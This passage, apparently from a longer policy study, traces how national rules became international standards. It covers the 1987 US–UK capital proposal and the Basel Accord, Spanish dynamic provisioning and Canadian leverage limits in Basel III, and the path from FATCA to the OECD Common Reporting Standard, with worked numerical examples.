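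American regulators compared capital with total assets regardless of risk, so a Treasury bill needed as much capital as a loan to an oil driller. The ratio also left out promises that do not appear on a balance sheet, such as a guarantee to pay a customer's debt if the customer cannot. Jeffrey Bardos, in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Quarterly Review* (1988), reports that standby letters of credit, one such guarantee, grew from 7.6 per cent of total assets at the ten largest American banks in 1981 to 11.6 per cent in mid-1985. Bardos thinks the lack of a capital requirement probably encouraged this growth.

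The pressure to act came from Latin America, where governments began to have trouble repaying American banks in 1982. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) needed more money to lend to these countries, and many members of Congress saw providing it as a bailout of the banks. Congress eventually approved the money, but in November 1983 it also passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which required regulators to set minimum capital levels. To address foreign competition, the act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *International Lending Supervision* (2016), also instructed the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to work towards "maintaining and, where appropriate, strengthening the capital bases" of their international lenders.

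The search for foreign followers was therefore part of the law from the start, but it went badly at first. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, raised the matter with other central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel in March 1984. According to Amrein's *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (2024), Volcker suggested a simple ratio of 5 per cent, and the governors rejected it. An insider told Kapstein that the plan was "greeted with a yawn".

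The governors had some reason to be unimpressed. France had introduced a risk-related standard in 1979, and German law also made some distinctions by risk. A committee of the European Economic Community had worked out weights of 0, 20 and 100 per cent for monitoring banks in its member states. These countries saw the American rule as less developed than their own. A state is in a weak position to use its rule as a precedent if the others think they already have a better one.

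American regulators responded in January 1986 by publishing a proposal to switch to a risk-weighted method that resembled British practice. Most banks supported it in principle but complained that foreign competitors would not have to comply. In the autumn the regulators put the proposal aside and began talks with the Bank of England.

### The joint proposal of January 1987

The British had their own motives. Tamura's study of Japan's part in the accord, *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (2005), lists three: the need to deal with off-balance-sheet business as London reformed its financial markets, dislike of the standard emerging in the European Community, and competition in London from Japanese banks with little capital.

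The United States and Britain published their proposal on bank capital, which had three main parts, on 8 January 1987. In the Bank of England's notice, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the regulators said they hoped it would provide a basis for others, "notably Japan", to follow.

- **Capital.** The two countries counted different things as capital, so they split it into two classes. Shareholders' money and similar funds counted without limit. Instruments that only one of the countries had accepted, including certain convertible bonds and preferred shares, counted up to a limit.
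- **Risk weights.** Five weights of 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent replaced the longer British scale. They depended mainly on the kind of borrower.
- **Off-balance-sheet items.** A bank converted each promise into an equivalent loan and then weighted it like one. A full guarantee counted at 100 per cent of its value and a performance bond at 50. An unused promise to lend counted at between 10 and 50 per cent, depending on its length.

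If a bank guaranteed $100 of a company's debt, the old American ratio required no capital for the guarantee. The joint proposal counted it as $100 × 100% × 100% = $100 of weighted assets, the same as a loan.

The regulators promised a common minimum ratio but did not say what it would be. They also warned that some of the weights were a "crude measure". A bank's loan to its own government carries almost no risk of default, but the price of a government bond falls when interest rates rise. The small weight on government securities was a stand-in for this interest-rate risk until there was a better way to measure it.

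### Japan's objection

Japan was the obvious next country to persuade, because its banks did more than a third of the world's international lending. In December 1986, a month before the announcement, American officials had told the Japanese Ministry of Finance about the bilateral talks.

Japanese banks held large amounts of company shares, recorded in their accounts at the original purchase price. Share prices had since risen enormously, and the banks sometimes sold shares to cover losses. Japan's guidelines therefore let banks count 70 per cent of these unrealised gains as capital. Under the joint American and British proposal, they could count none. When the committee of bank supervisors in Basel took up the proposal in April 1987, the Japanese delegates opposed using it as a starting point and were isolated. American and British delegates replied that share prices were too volatile to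 rely on.

In June a Federal Reserve delegation visited Japan, and the ministry gave it a comparison based on the joint formula. Japanese banks had very low ratios, British banks had very high ones and American banks were in between. The ministry then pointed out that Moody's, an American credit rating agency, gave its highest rating to nine major Japanese banks but to only one of the large American banks. The Americans softened their position after this.

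The Japanese answer was clever because it questioned the formula itself, on the grounds that it misjudged Japan's own banks. Opponents of the American sulphur results had accepted the results and doubted only that they applied elsewhere. But the banks' credit ratings were poor evidence against the formula, because they partly reflected a belief that the Japanese government would not let a large bank fail, rather than the banks' own ability to absorb losses.

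Regulators from the three countries agreed in London in September 1987 that Japanese banks could count 45 per cent of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, roughly what would be left after tax if they sold the shares. With the stock market booming, the banks were broadly satisfied.

### From the draft to the accord

The Basel Committee published a draft on 10 December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988. The smaller members had joined the serious bargaining late, and some resented it. Markus Lusser of the Swiss National Bank warned that willingness to cooperate internationally "could suffer damage in the long run", according to *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011).

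The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) kept the two classes of capital, now called tier 1 and tier 2. Tier 1 consisted of shareholders' equity and published reserves and had to make up at least half of a bank's total capital. The five weights became 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent. By the end of 1992, an international bank needed capital of at least 8 per cent of its weighted assets.

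Three countries in particular got something out of the definition of capital and the weights:

| Country | What it wanted | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 70 per cent of unrealised gains on shares | 45 per cent, in tier 2 |
| France | Credit for reserves that its banks had built up against bad loans | General reserves in tier 2, with a provisional cap, and the same weight for banks throughout the OECD |
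| Germany | A strict definition of capital | A strict tier 1, but a broad tier 2 as well |

Germany probably got the least of what it wanted. A footnote to the accord records that one unnamed member still believed only core capital should count and would keep pressing for a change. That matches the German position as Blom describes it. The looser tier 2 did, however, include *Genussscheine*, a German security with features of both shares and bonds.

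The 8 per cent came from negotiation and from test calculations that the committee had been running since 1984. Peter Cooke, the committee's chairman, later said that the number was set "by the seat of the pants". Goodhart's history of the committee, *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, draws on its archives and on interviews. In Amrein's summary, Goodhart thinks the number "emerged naturally", since most banks already had ratios of between 7 and 10 per cent. These views are compatible, because the tests showed what ratios most banks could manage but nobody had calculated how much capital a safe bank needs.

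Earlier suggestions for the minimum capital ratio had been 10 per cent and then 9. The committee's tests showed that French and Japanese banks were short of capital. American and British banks could meet the proposed levels only by counting subordinated debt as capital, which the accord allowed within limits. If a bank fails, it repays this debt after its other debts.

### One balance sheet under the rules

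The table uses a hypothetical American bank with $400 of assets, divided equally between short-term government debt, short-term loans to other banks, home mortgages and loans to companies. It applies 8 per cent to both sets of weights because the joint proposal had no minimum ratio.

| $100 of each asset | Weighted amount, joint proposal | Weighted amount, accord |
|---|---|---|
| Government debt | $10 | $0 |
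| Loans to other banks | $25 | $20 |
| Home mortgages | $100 | $50 |
| Loans to companies | $100 | $100 |
| Total weighted assets | $235 | $170 |
| Capital at 8 per cent | $18.80 | $13.60 |
| Capital as a share of all assets | 4.7% | 3.4% |

The 8 per cent requirement therefore comes to 3.4 per cent of this bank's total assets. Volcker's simple ratio of 5 per cent would have required $20, whatever mix of assets the bank held.

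The changes to the weights between the proposal and the accord lowered this bank's requirement by more than a quarter. Most of the reduction came from the lower weight on mortgages, which European supervisors regarded as safe because losses had been low in most industrial countries. American supervisors had doubts because house prices in parts of the United States had fallen sharply when local industries did badly, and the first American version of the December draft kept mortgages at 100 per cent. The United States and Britain, which had started the process, lost this dispute over whether evidence from some countries applied to others.

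The bank in this example could respond by replacing its company loans with government debt, which would reduce its weighted assets to $70 and its required capital to $5.60. Under a simple ratio, the same swap would not reduce required capital, so American banks had little reason to hold safe assets under their old rule.

### Evidence or the threat of exclusion

A proposal that had drawn little interest from central bankers in 1984 succeeded in 1988. Kapstein attributes its success to a combination of market pressure, shared knowledge about the risks of international banking, and leadership by the United States and Britain. On this account, the joint text mattered because it showed that a common measure was workable. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the proposal succeeded because of American power. In their view, Congress had imposed a cost on American banks, and regulators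 threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American market to shift some of that cost to Japanese competitors.

The joint proposal was too weak as evidence to support Kapstein's account, because it never took effect. No bank complied with it, so there were no compliance costs to report. Britain had used risk weights since 1980, but the United States had no experience with them, so the proposal was a British method with American endorsement and did not combine independent results from two countries.

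The committee needed little convincing about risk weighting. Goodhart found that several people sat on two or three of the European and Basel groups working on capital at the same time, and they had been discussing risk weights for years. The accord's 20 per cent weight for loans to banks matches the European Community's earlier figure, not the 25 per cent in the joint American and British proposal. The definition of capital was harder, and the joint proposal helped by showing that two countries with conflicting definitions could agree by putting the disputed items in a limited second class. This approach adapted an idea from the committee, which had earlier sorted capital into six tiers to compare banks.

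The January 1987 deal between the United States and Britain made it riskier for other countries to stay out. A bank that lost access to London could have moved business to New York, or the reverse, but no bank could easily do without both. According to Blom, American authorities postponed licences for several Japanese banks, and policymakers in both countries made statements aimed at bringing Japan into line. Tamura, who interviewed Japanese officials, found that Japanese banks feared exclusion from both centres. Amrein says the bilateral deal presented the Basel committee with a fait accompli and greatly accelerated its work.

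The explanation based on threats alone also has problems. Japan's finance ministry already wanted its banks to hold more capital, and its own 1986 guidelines had had little effect. It used the foreign negotiations against its domestic opponents, privately warning bankers that the terms might be harsh and encouraging them to raise money early. Officials forced into a bad deal would have been unlikely to do that. Blom adds that confidential interviews from the 1990s contradict the claim that the United States shifted its costs to competitors.

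The size of the Japanese concession also suggests that the threat had limits, because shutting out the banks that did a third of international lending would have hurt New York and London too. The concession itself also made signing easier. In the opening section's worked example, a penalty for staying out lowered the threshold for signing from 0.5 to 0.4. If a concession like the 45 per cent rule also cut the loss L from 1 to 0.7, the threshold would fall to about 0.29.

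The threat of exclusion probably explains the timing and Japan's participation. It explains much less of the content, which came from European work, British practice and the concessions each member could extract. There is little direct evidence on whether the threat influenced France and Germany. Both belonged to a Community that was already writing a common ratio for its banks, and they might have reached a similar rule without pressure from London and New York.

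### The flaws that spread

The accord's critics focus on its weights, whose basic design came from the joint proposal. Both texts classify loans by the kind of borrower and ignore the borrower's creditworthiness. A bank needs $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company, whether the company has excellent credit or is close to bankruptcy. The weaker company pays more interest, so a bank earns more on the same capital by lending to it. GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals* reports the criticism that this "one-size-fits-all" approach gave banks a reason to choose riskier loans.

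Other flaws entered during the negotiations. The joint proposal had counted 10 per cent of an unused promise to lend that the bank formally reviewed every year. The accord counted nothing for promises of a year or less and 50 per cent for longer ones. A bank therefore needed $4 of capital to promise a company $100 for thirteen months, but none to promise it for twelve. Blom argues that, more generally, the accord encouraged banks to move into business that would not appear on their balance sheets. American regulators had set out to solve this problem in 1985.

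The Japanese concession turned out worst for Japan. Suppose the bank in the example has $7 of tier 1 capital and, in place of some of its company loans, holds shares that it bought for $15 and that have the same weight. The shares are now worth $30. The bank can count 45 per cent of the $15 gain, or $6.75, as capital, which brings its total to $13.75, just over the minimum. If share prices then halve, the gain disappears and its capital ratio falls from 8.1 per cent to 4.1, even though no borrower has defaulted.

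Japanese share prices fell by about half after 1989. In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that eleven large Japanese banks would have an average capital ratio of 8.4 per cent with the Nikkei share index at 24,500, and 7.4 per cent with it at 18,500. American and British delegates had warned of this in 1987 but accepted the 45 per cent because they needed Japan's agreement.

The Basel Committee also added a distinction between rich and poor countries. The joint proposal had left country risk out of the weights, but banking associations in all the member countries asked for some distinction. The committee chose to favour members of the OECD, plus a few countries with special lending arrangements with the IMF. In its *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, it described this line as "arbitrary". Foreign-currency loans to governments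 inside the group could have a weight of zero, while loans to any other government had a weight of 100 per cent, however good its repayment record.

The committee agreed on more detailed risk weights in 2004 and tightened the definition of capital after the 2008 crisis. By the late 1990s, according to Quillin, more than 100 countries had already implemented the original version, even though it had no enforcement mechanism. Many of them were outside the OECD and had no part in the committee's decision to treat their governments as worse risks than any OECD member.

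## Spanish and Canadian bank rules and the third Basel Accord

The financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed two weaknesses in the Basel capital rules. Banks had put too little aside during the boom, and some had borrowed heavily to buy assets whose risk weights were far too low. When the Basel Committee started work on a third accord in 2009, Spain already had a rule aimed at the first weakness and Canada had one aimed at the second. Both countries' banks had come through 2008 better than most, so officials elsewhere took an interest in both rules. Spain's banks later suffered heavy losses, and its rule became much less persuasive as a precedent.

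### Saving for losses that nobody can see yet

A provision is an amount that a bank deducts from its profit to cover loans that borrowers may not repay. Banks mostly make provisions when borrowers fall behind on payments, so they deduct little in a boom and a lot in a recession, when they can least afford it. Spain was an extreme case in 1999, when its banks had the lowest provisions relative to loans in the OECD.

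Spain had also just joined the euro, and interest rates that suited the euro area as a whole were too low for its economy. According to *Dynamic Provisioning* (Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero, 2013), credit was growing by about 15 per cent a year and the Bank of Spain could no longer raise rates itself. In July 2000 the Bank introduced an extra provision, which became known as dynamic provisioning. It hoped to slow lending by making new loans more expensive for banks, and to protect banks from the losses that would follow the boom.

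Jesús Saurina, in *Loan loss provisions in Spain. A working macroprudential tool*, sets out the formula in force from 2005. A bank's general provision for the year was

α × (growth in loans) + β × (total loans) − specific provisions,

where specific provisions cover loans that have already gone bad. The Bank of Spain set α at the average loss hidden in new loans, and β at the average level of specific provisions over a whole business cycle. For most company loans α was 1.8 per cent and β 0.65. The table applies these rates to an invented bank.

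| € million | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Total loans at the end of the year | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Growth in loans during the year | 100 | 0 |
| Specific provisions | 2 | 12 |
| General provision | 1.8 + 7.15 − 2 = 6.95 | 0 + 7.15 − 12 = −4.85 |
| Total deducted from profit | 8.95 | 7.15 |

Without the general provision, the bank would deduct 2 in the good year and 12 in the bad year. With it, the bank sets aside 6.95 in the good year and draws on that money in the bad year.

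The formula also capped the fund at 1.25 × α × total loans, or €24.75 million for this bank, because the fund would otherwise keep growing throughout a long boom. If the bank's loans kept growing by 10 per cent a year and bad loans stayed as rare, a fund that started empty would reach the cap in its fifth year, and Spain's boom lasted eight. Once at the cap, the fund could grow only as fast as the loans.

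### The model of 2009

By the end of 2007, Spanish banks had total provisions worth 1.33 per cent of their assets, on top of capital worth 5.78 per cent. Saurina, who ran the Bank of Spain's financial stability department, calculated that when the downturn came, specific provisions rose tenfold in about two years, from 0.05 per cent of loans to more than 0.5 per cent. Total provisions rose only from 0.15 per cent to 0.35 per cent, because banks were drawing on their general funds.

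Foreign supervisors were keen to learn how Spain's dynamic provisioning worked. Clark, in *Provisioning for the future*, interviewed José María Roldán, the Bank of Spain's head of banking regulation, who also chaired a group within the Basel Committee. Spain's two largest banks had reported good results for 2008, while many European competitors announced huge losses. In June 2009 a working group of EU finance officials supported dynamic provisioning, according to the Council of the European Union's *Final Report of the EFC Working Group on Pro-Cyclicality* (2009). The European Commission planned to propose a law that October. It consulted on a version based explicitly on the Spanish system, according to GlobalCapital's *Central bank mandate to tinker won't fix broken capital buffers*.

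This was good evidence that the rule was feasible, based on nine years of data. But the downturn had barely begun, and at that stage banks with adequate funds would have looked much the same as banks with inadequate ones. The two best-performing banks were also weak evidence for the rule, because both had large businesses abroad and the Bank of Spain's formula was designed for loans in Spain.

The Spanish system was also hard to transfer to other countries. The Bank of Spain calculated α and β from a register covering almost every loan in the country, with comparable records going back to the late 1980s. In its note to accounting standard-setters, circulated as the IASB's *Spanish Provisions under IFRS* (2009), the bank conceded that it could not have introduced the system without this register. Any country without similar records would have had to guess its rates.

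### Why the accord chose capital instead

The Spanish note was for a joint meeting in March 2009 of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London and its American counterpart, which between them write most of the world's accounting rules. Both boards let banks set aside money only for losses that had already occurred. They worried that a bank free to provide for future losses could hide profits in good years and release them in bad ones, misleading investors.

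Spain answered in the note that its provisions covered losses that had already occurred but that nobody could yet match to a particular loan, and that these losses took longer to surface in a boom. It added that banks could not manipulate a published formula and had to disclose the general provision separately. It described proper measurement of losses as the system's "sole objective", although the Bank of Spain had also wanted to restrain lending. In the attached slides, Spain weakened its argument by asking the IASB for more flexible rules, which it would hardly have needed if the existing ones already allowed its method.

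American officials were interested but doubtful. In *Loan Loss Provisioning and Pro-cyclicality* (2009), John Dugan, who supervised America's national banks and co-chaired an international working group on provisions, told international bankers that the Spanish approach had "initial appeal" but questioned whether it was compatible with the basic idea of recognising a loss.

The Basel Committee writes capital rules but not accounting standards, so it could not settle this dispute. The EU working group had noted that dynamic provisions would require a change in accounting standards but capital buffers would not. Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero think the difficulty of reconciling American and European accounting partly explains why the committee took the "easier route" of capital.

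Their other explanation is that Spain's banks got worse. A simulation from the time the rule was designed had assumed a four-year boom, with credit growing by 13 per cent a year. The actual boom lasted twice as long, and credit grew by an average of 16 per cent a year. The Bank of Spain had also loosened the rule in 2004, when the fund had reached nearly five times the value of bad loans. Spanish banks had complained that foreign competitors had no such burden, and international accounting bodies had said the rule concealed banks' true condition. Foreign accounting standards had therefore weakened the rule five years before Spain asked the standard-setters to learn from it.

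The rule did not work as designed in the bust either. Investors who had asked few questions during the boom now wanted banks to hold more of their own funds, so banks could not run down the general fund and pay out the profit this released. Total provisions rose from 3.4 per cent of loans to 5.7 per cent in 2010, although the formula was meant to keep them fairly steady. In 2011 European regulators told banks to raise their capital to 9 per cent of risk-weighted assets and refused to count the Spanish provisions towards it. In June 2012 the Spanish government asked other euro countries for up to €100 billion to rescue its banks and used about €41 billion.

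The dates suggest that accounting mattered more to the choice itself. The committee published Basel III in December 2010, before the worst Spanish losses were known. But GlobalCapital had already reported in late 2009 that policymakers had noticed the Spanish rule's failure to stop one of the world's worst housing bubbles. The later losses probably did more to ensure that nobody reopened the question.

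Basel III's countercyclical buffer keeps the Spanish idea of building up protection against losses in good years and drawing on it in bad ones, but almost none of the method. National authorities can require extra capital of up to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets when credit is growing too fast. They use their own judgment, guided by the ratio of credit to national income, whereas the Spanish formula worked automatically. The buffer also covers foreign banks' lending in the country, because their home supervisors agree to apply the same rate. This deals with the Spanish banks' complaint about competitors, whether or not the drafters had Spain in mind.

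### What the rule did to lending

The best evidence on the Spanish rule appeared after Basel III was agreed. In *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply* (2012), Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues used the Bank of Spain's loan register for 1999 to 2010, which covered more than 100,000 firms and 175 banks. Two of the four economists worked at the Bank of Spain, so they were evaluating their employer's policy.

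A recession reduces both the supply of loans and the demand for them, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not have isolated the Spanish rule's effect on supply. The researchers instead used differences in how the formula affected banks, which depended on the mix of loans each one held. Many Spanish firms borrowed from several banks at once. If two banks lend to the same firm and only one has to set aside much more money, the firm's own prospects are unlikely to explain a difference in how their lending to it changes.

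In 2000, the banks that had to set aside more in provisions cut their lending to the same firm by more than other banks did. But firms borrowed elsewhere, and within three quarters there was no discernible fall in their total credit. The study found no effect on their assets, employment or survival.

During the crisis, by contrast, banks that had built up larger funds beforehand cut their lending by less, and firms could not easily replace a bank that had stopped lending. In the final version, which Jiménez and colleagues published in 2017, an extra percentage point of buffer raised credit to firms by 9 percentage points, their employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. A full percentage point is a large difference, since the average general fund at the end of 2007 was only about 1.2 per cent of loans.

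These are good estimates of how firms with better-protected banks fared compared with firms whose banks were less protected. They cannot show how large Spain's boom or crisis would have been without the rule, because it applied to every bank. The finding for 2000 also suggests why the rule did little to slow the boom, since credit moved towards less affected lenders, a form of leakage within one country. Saurina had already conceded that dynamic provisions had "not been able to tame the lending cycle".

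The Spanish rule was therefore reasonably good at helping banks absorb losses but poor at slowing credit growth. Its supporters had recommended it for both purposes in 2009, so the housing crash seemed to discredit the whole idea, even though the rule had helped with losses.

### Canada's limit on total assets

Canada's rule was older and much simpler. In 1980 its largest banks had, on average, about 40 dollars of assets for each dollar of capital. The regulator then set a ceiling of 30 from 1982 and 20 from 1991, and from 2000 let banks in good standing go up to 23. Like the old American ratio, the ceiling did not use risk weights.

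Bordeleau, Crawford and Graham (2009), in *Regulatory Constraints on Bank Leverage*, compared the growth of assets relative to shareholders' equity between the end of 2003 and the third quarter of 2007.

| Large banks | Limit on total leverage | Change in assets per unit of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | +1.2 |
| United States, commercial banks | Yes | −0.3 |
| United States, investment banks | No | +8.1 |
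| Britain | No | +7.0 |
| Continental Europe | No | +5.9 |

British banks looked almost unchanged over the same period on the risk-weighted measure. The Swiss bank UBS seemed well capitalised while it was buying securities based on American subprime mortgages. Its models rated these securities as low-risk, but it later lost heavily on them.

Most of the people who cited the Canadian limit were Canadian. The Bank of Canada's *Financial System Review* (2009) published an article on it in June, and Bordeleau and colleagues, also at the bank, followed with a paper in December. Julie Dickson, the head of Canada's banking regulator, defended the limit as a complement to the Basel rules. A Canadian finance official co-chaired a G20 working group that listed leverage ceilings among its options. For support from outside Canada, Bordeleau and colleagues cited Philipp Hildebrand of the Swiss National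 Bank, who argued from what had gone wrong at Switzerland's two big banks. Switzerland had introduced its own leverage limits in 2008, so the case for a global limit rested on bank failings abroad at least as much as on Canada's success.

Sceptics had a strong counterexample in the United States, where commercial banks also had a leverage limit. The EU working group pointed out in a footnote that this limit had not prevented bank crises. Borrowing had grown in investment banks and off-balance-sheet vehicles that the limit did not cover. There was less room for this in Canada, because six banks held about 90 per cent of bank assets and had bought most of the big investment dealers in the late 1980s. The limit may have worked in Canada because its banking was so concentrated, which few other countries could copy.

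Other explanations for Canada's good record had little to do with leverage. Lev Ratnovski of the International Monetary Fund and Rocco Huang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia compared 72 large banks in 2009 and found that reliance on ordinary deposits robustly predicted how well a bank survived. Canadian banks had plenty of depositors, who are slower to withdraw their money than the money-market lenders who stopped funding banks in 2007 and 2008. Ratnovski and Huang also credited features of Canadian regulation and the Canadian market that discouraged risky lending. Bordeleau and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of the leverage limit was hard to quantify.

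Canada had no banking disaster like Spain's to cast doubt on its leverage limit, and Basel III did include a leverage ratio. It requires tier 1 capital of at least 3 per cent of a bank's total exposures, which allows about 33 dollars of exposures for each dollar of tier 1. Canada's ceiling of 20 times capital is equivalent to 5 per cent, although it counted tier 2 capital as well. A bank with $80 of tier 1 capital and $20 of tier 2 could have held $2,000 of assets under the Canadian rule and can hold about $2,670 under Basel III. Basel counts more off-balance-sheet business, which narrows the gap, but the committee plainly took the principle from countries with such limits and did not adopt Canada's number.

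### The two tools in 2025 and 2026

Accounting boards eventually abandoned the rule that a loss must already have occurred, but they adopted different models, neither of which includes anything like Spain's β. International standards changed in 2018, and American standards for large listed banks changed in 2020.

Use of the countercyclical buffer varies widely. Britain has required 2 per cent since July 2023, while American regulators had never raised theirs above zero by the end of 2025. Spain's buffer stayed at zero until October 2025, when a rate of 0.5 per cent took effect. Spain and Britain now want a positive buffer in ordinary times as well as in booms, so that they can release it if a shock arrives without warning. Britain released its buffer in March 2020, cutting the rate from 1 per cent to zero at the start of the pandemic. A buffer that is positive in ordinary times is closer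 to the Spanish provisions than the original Basel design was, because supervisors don't have to spot a boom before banks start building it.

Canada replaced its own assets-to-capital multiple with the Basel leverage ratio in 2015, and since 2023 its largest banks have had to hold half a percentage point more than the minimum. The United States has loosened its requirements. Its eight largest banking groups used to need a leverage ratio of 5 per cent, and their main deposit-taking subsidiaries 6 per cent. In November 2025 regulators replaced these figures with lower ones tied to each group's importance to the financial system, effective April 2026. They argued that the old limit had begun to constrain banks more than the risk-weighted rules did, which discouraged them from holding and trading US government bonds.

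## American tax rules on foreign accounts and profits, and the global standards that followed

Since 2010, governments have made banks report their foreign customers to tax authorities. The United States started this with a law aimed only at its own taxpayers, and other governments copied much of the law's reporting system into a global standard that the United States has never joined. A later American tax on companies' foreign profits similarly helped to shape a global minimum tax from which American companies are now largely exempt.

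### A law that foreign banks could not ignore

The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income, wherever they live. An American with an undeclared account in Zurich could avoid the tax as long as the bank kept quiet, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had little power over a Swiss bank. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which became law in March 2010, put pressure on foreign banks through the income they earn in the United States. A bank had to find its American customers and report their accounts to the IRS. If it refused, whoever paid it American interest or dividends had to withhold 30 per cent of the payment.

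The charge applied to the gross payment, according to the OECD's *The CRS Implementation Handbook*. Suppose a bank receives $10 million of interest on American bonds and pays $9 million on the money it borrowed to buy them. A 30 per cent charge on the interest would take $3 million, turning the bank's $1 million profit into a $2 million loss. The law also covered the proceeds of selling American securities, as JD Supra explains, though the IRS dropped that part before it took effect.

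A foreign bank would not have fully escaped the rules by selling all its American assets, because participating banks had to withhold money from some payments to banks that stayed out. Participating banks also had to close the accounts of customers who refused to cooperate.

FATCA therefore began as leverage. In the opening section's worked example, a penalty for staying out made country B readier to sign. If the penalty is larger than the loss B would suffer from high compliance costs, B signs even if it is certain that costs will be high, so its signature doesn't show what costs it expects.

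### Sending the reports through governments

European banks that obeyed FATCA risked breaking privacy and other laws at home. In February 2012 the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain announced a way around the problem in the UK government's *Joint Statement regarding an Intergovernmental Approach to Improving International Tax Compliance*. It worked as follows:

1. A bank looks for accounts that seem to belong to Americans.
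2. It reports them to its own country's tax authority, as a new domestic law requires.
3. That authority sends the information to the IRS every year under an existing tax treaty.
4. The IRS sends back information about accounts that the other country's residents hold in the United States.

In return, the United States agreed to stop withholding from banks in the partner country. Those banks would not have to close uncooperative customers' accounts or sign a separate contract with the IRS.

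The six governments published a model agreement on these lines in July 2012. According to Clearstream's *FATCA joint implementation statements by U.S. Treasury, Japan and Switzerland* (2012), Japan and Switzerland negotiated a second version, under which banks report directly to the IRS. Only the first version, Model 1, became the basis of the global standard.

The joint statement committed all six governments to work on "adapting FATCA in the medium term to a common model". In the US Treasury's *Joint Communique* on the model agreement, they promised to work towards common reporting standards with the OECD and, where appropriate, the European Union. The Europeans were therefore promoting a text that they had helped to write. Besides relief from a penalty, it gave them information about their own taxpayers, which the 2010 law had not provided.

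### From a bilateral model to a global standard

The European governments soon began citing the agreements. In April 2013 the five finance ministers told the European Commission that they would promote the agreements "as the new international standard" (G5, 2013). They also announced a pilot project to exchange information among themselves on the same model, which they called a template for a wider treaty.

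A month later 17 EU states, including the original five, supported the pilot in a statement reproduced in the Tax Justice Network's *Is a new multilateral automatic information exchange platform crystallising?* (2013). They saw a "unique opportunity" to move from bilateral deals to a multilateral system, and warned that competing standards would cost businesses and tax authorities more. They credited the Union's own experience as well as the American agreements. Since 2005, under the Savings Directive, most member states had automatically shared information about interest paid to each other's residents.

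These citations are better evidence of influence than American officials' praise for sulphur trading, because they came from governments that had first seen FATCA as a threat to their banks. But the five governments also stood to gain tax revenue from wider information exchange, so they were not neutral judges of its cost.

Under the Savings Directive, Austria and Luxembourg could tax foreign savers' interest at source instead of naming the savers, and they were reportedly blocking amendments that would have ended this option. Their position began to look untenable once both planned to sign agreements with the United States, according to International Tax Review's *Global FATCA coming soon to a country near you*.

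European law required member states to end this inconsistency. Under Article 19 of the Union's directive on tax cooperation, a member state that cooperates more widely with an outside country may not refuse the same cooperation to another member state that wants it. In its *Proposal for a Council Directive amending Directive 2011/16/EU* (2013), the European Commission concluded that FATCA agreements triggered this clause. Luxembourg, for example, could not send account data to the United States and keep refusing it to Germany. American pressure thus gave other European governments leverage without their having to make any threats.

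Other events also pushed governments toward automatic exchange. In April 2013 journalists published leaked records of offshore companies, and the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, told G20 ministers that such scandals showed how much remained to be done. He also said that FATCA was "triggering rapid acceptance" of automatic exchange, according to Tax Journal's *OECD says FATCA legislation is ‘triggering rapid acceptance of automatic exchange’*. Without FATCA, governments would probably have expanded the Savings Directive, but more slowly and for fewer kinds of income.

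G20 leaders committed to automatic exchange of tax information in September 2013. The OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) in February 2014, and by May more than 60 jurisdictions had promised to adopt it. The OECD published a full commentary in July.

### What the standard copied and dropped

The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2014) states that the CRS "draws extensively" on the agreements for implementing FATCA. An unsigned meeting paper, *Summary Comparison of the Model Competent Authority Agreement*, compares the new texts with Model 1 section by section. Most entries read "the same" or "substantially the same", followed by a list of exceptions. None of the other cases has left such a direct record of copying.

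| | FATCA Model 1 agreement | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Information reported | Account balance, interest, dividends, sale proceeds and other income | Essentially the same, plus the customer's country of tax residence |
| People covered | American residents and citizens | Tax residents of any country taking part |
| Clues in existing accounts | Include an American birthplace or nationality | Birthplace and nationality dropped |
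| Individuals' existing accounts up to $50,000 | Governments may exempt them | No exemption |
| Small local banks | Exempt if they qualify | No such exemption |
| Shell companies | Bank reports Americans who control them | Bank reports controlling persons resident in any country taking part |
| Penalty | 30 per cent withholding if a bank does not comply | No withholding tax |

The CRS definitions of "investment entity", "financial asset" and "related entity" follow the US Treasury's own regulations rather than the agreements. The CRS also includes a simpler check modelled on one in Europe's Savings Directive. For existing accounts below $1 million, a bank can rely on a customer's documented address instead of searching its records for other clues to the customer's residence.

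Most of the deletions follow from the change in who is covered. The United States is almost alone in taxing by citizenship, so other countries had no use for a customer's birthplace. An exemption for banks with purely local customers makes sense when the only foreigners of interest are Americans, but not when nearly every country wants information about its own residents.

In its handbook, the OECD attributes the removal of the $50,000 threshold to a "policy decision" and gives no further reason. The change made the standard broader than the American original and became one of the banks' main complaints.

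The CRS also omits the 30 per cent tax that had made foreign banks cooperate. It relies instead on national penalties and on reviews by the Global Forum, a body of tax authorities that checks whether its members apply the rules. The Kyoto Protocol had likewise adopted tradable allowances without the automatic fine used in the United States.

### "The banks have already built the systems"

Supporters of the CRS argued that banks had to spend the money on FATCA anyway, so a similar global standard would add relatively little cost. The more usual argument from a national rule is that compliance turned out to be cheap. In the handbook, the OECD reports that many countries wanted to benefit from "the investments made for implementing" the agreements. In *OECD answers your questions about the global automatic exchange standard*, an OECD official told International Tax Review that both governments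 and business had given a "strong steer" to build on FATCA.

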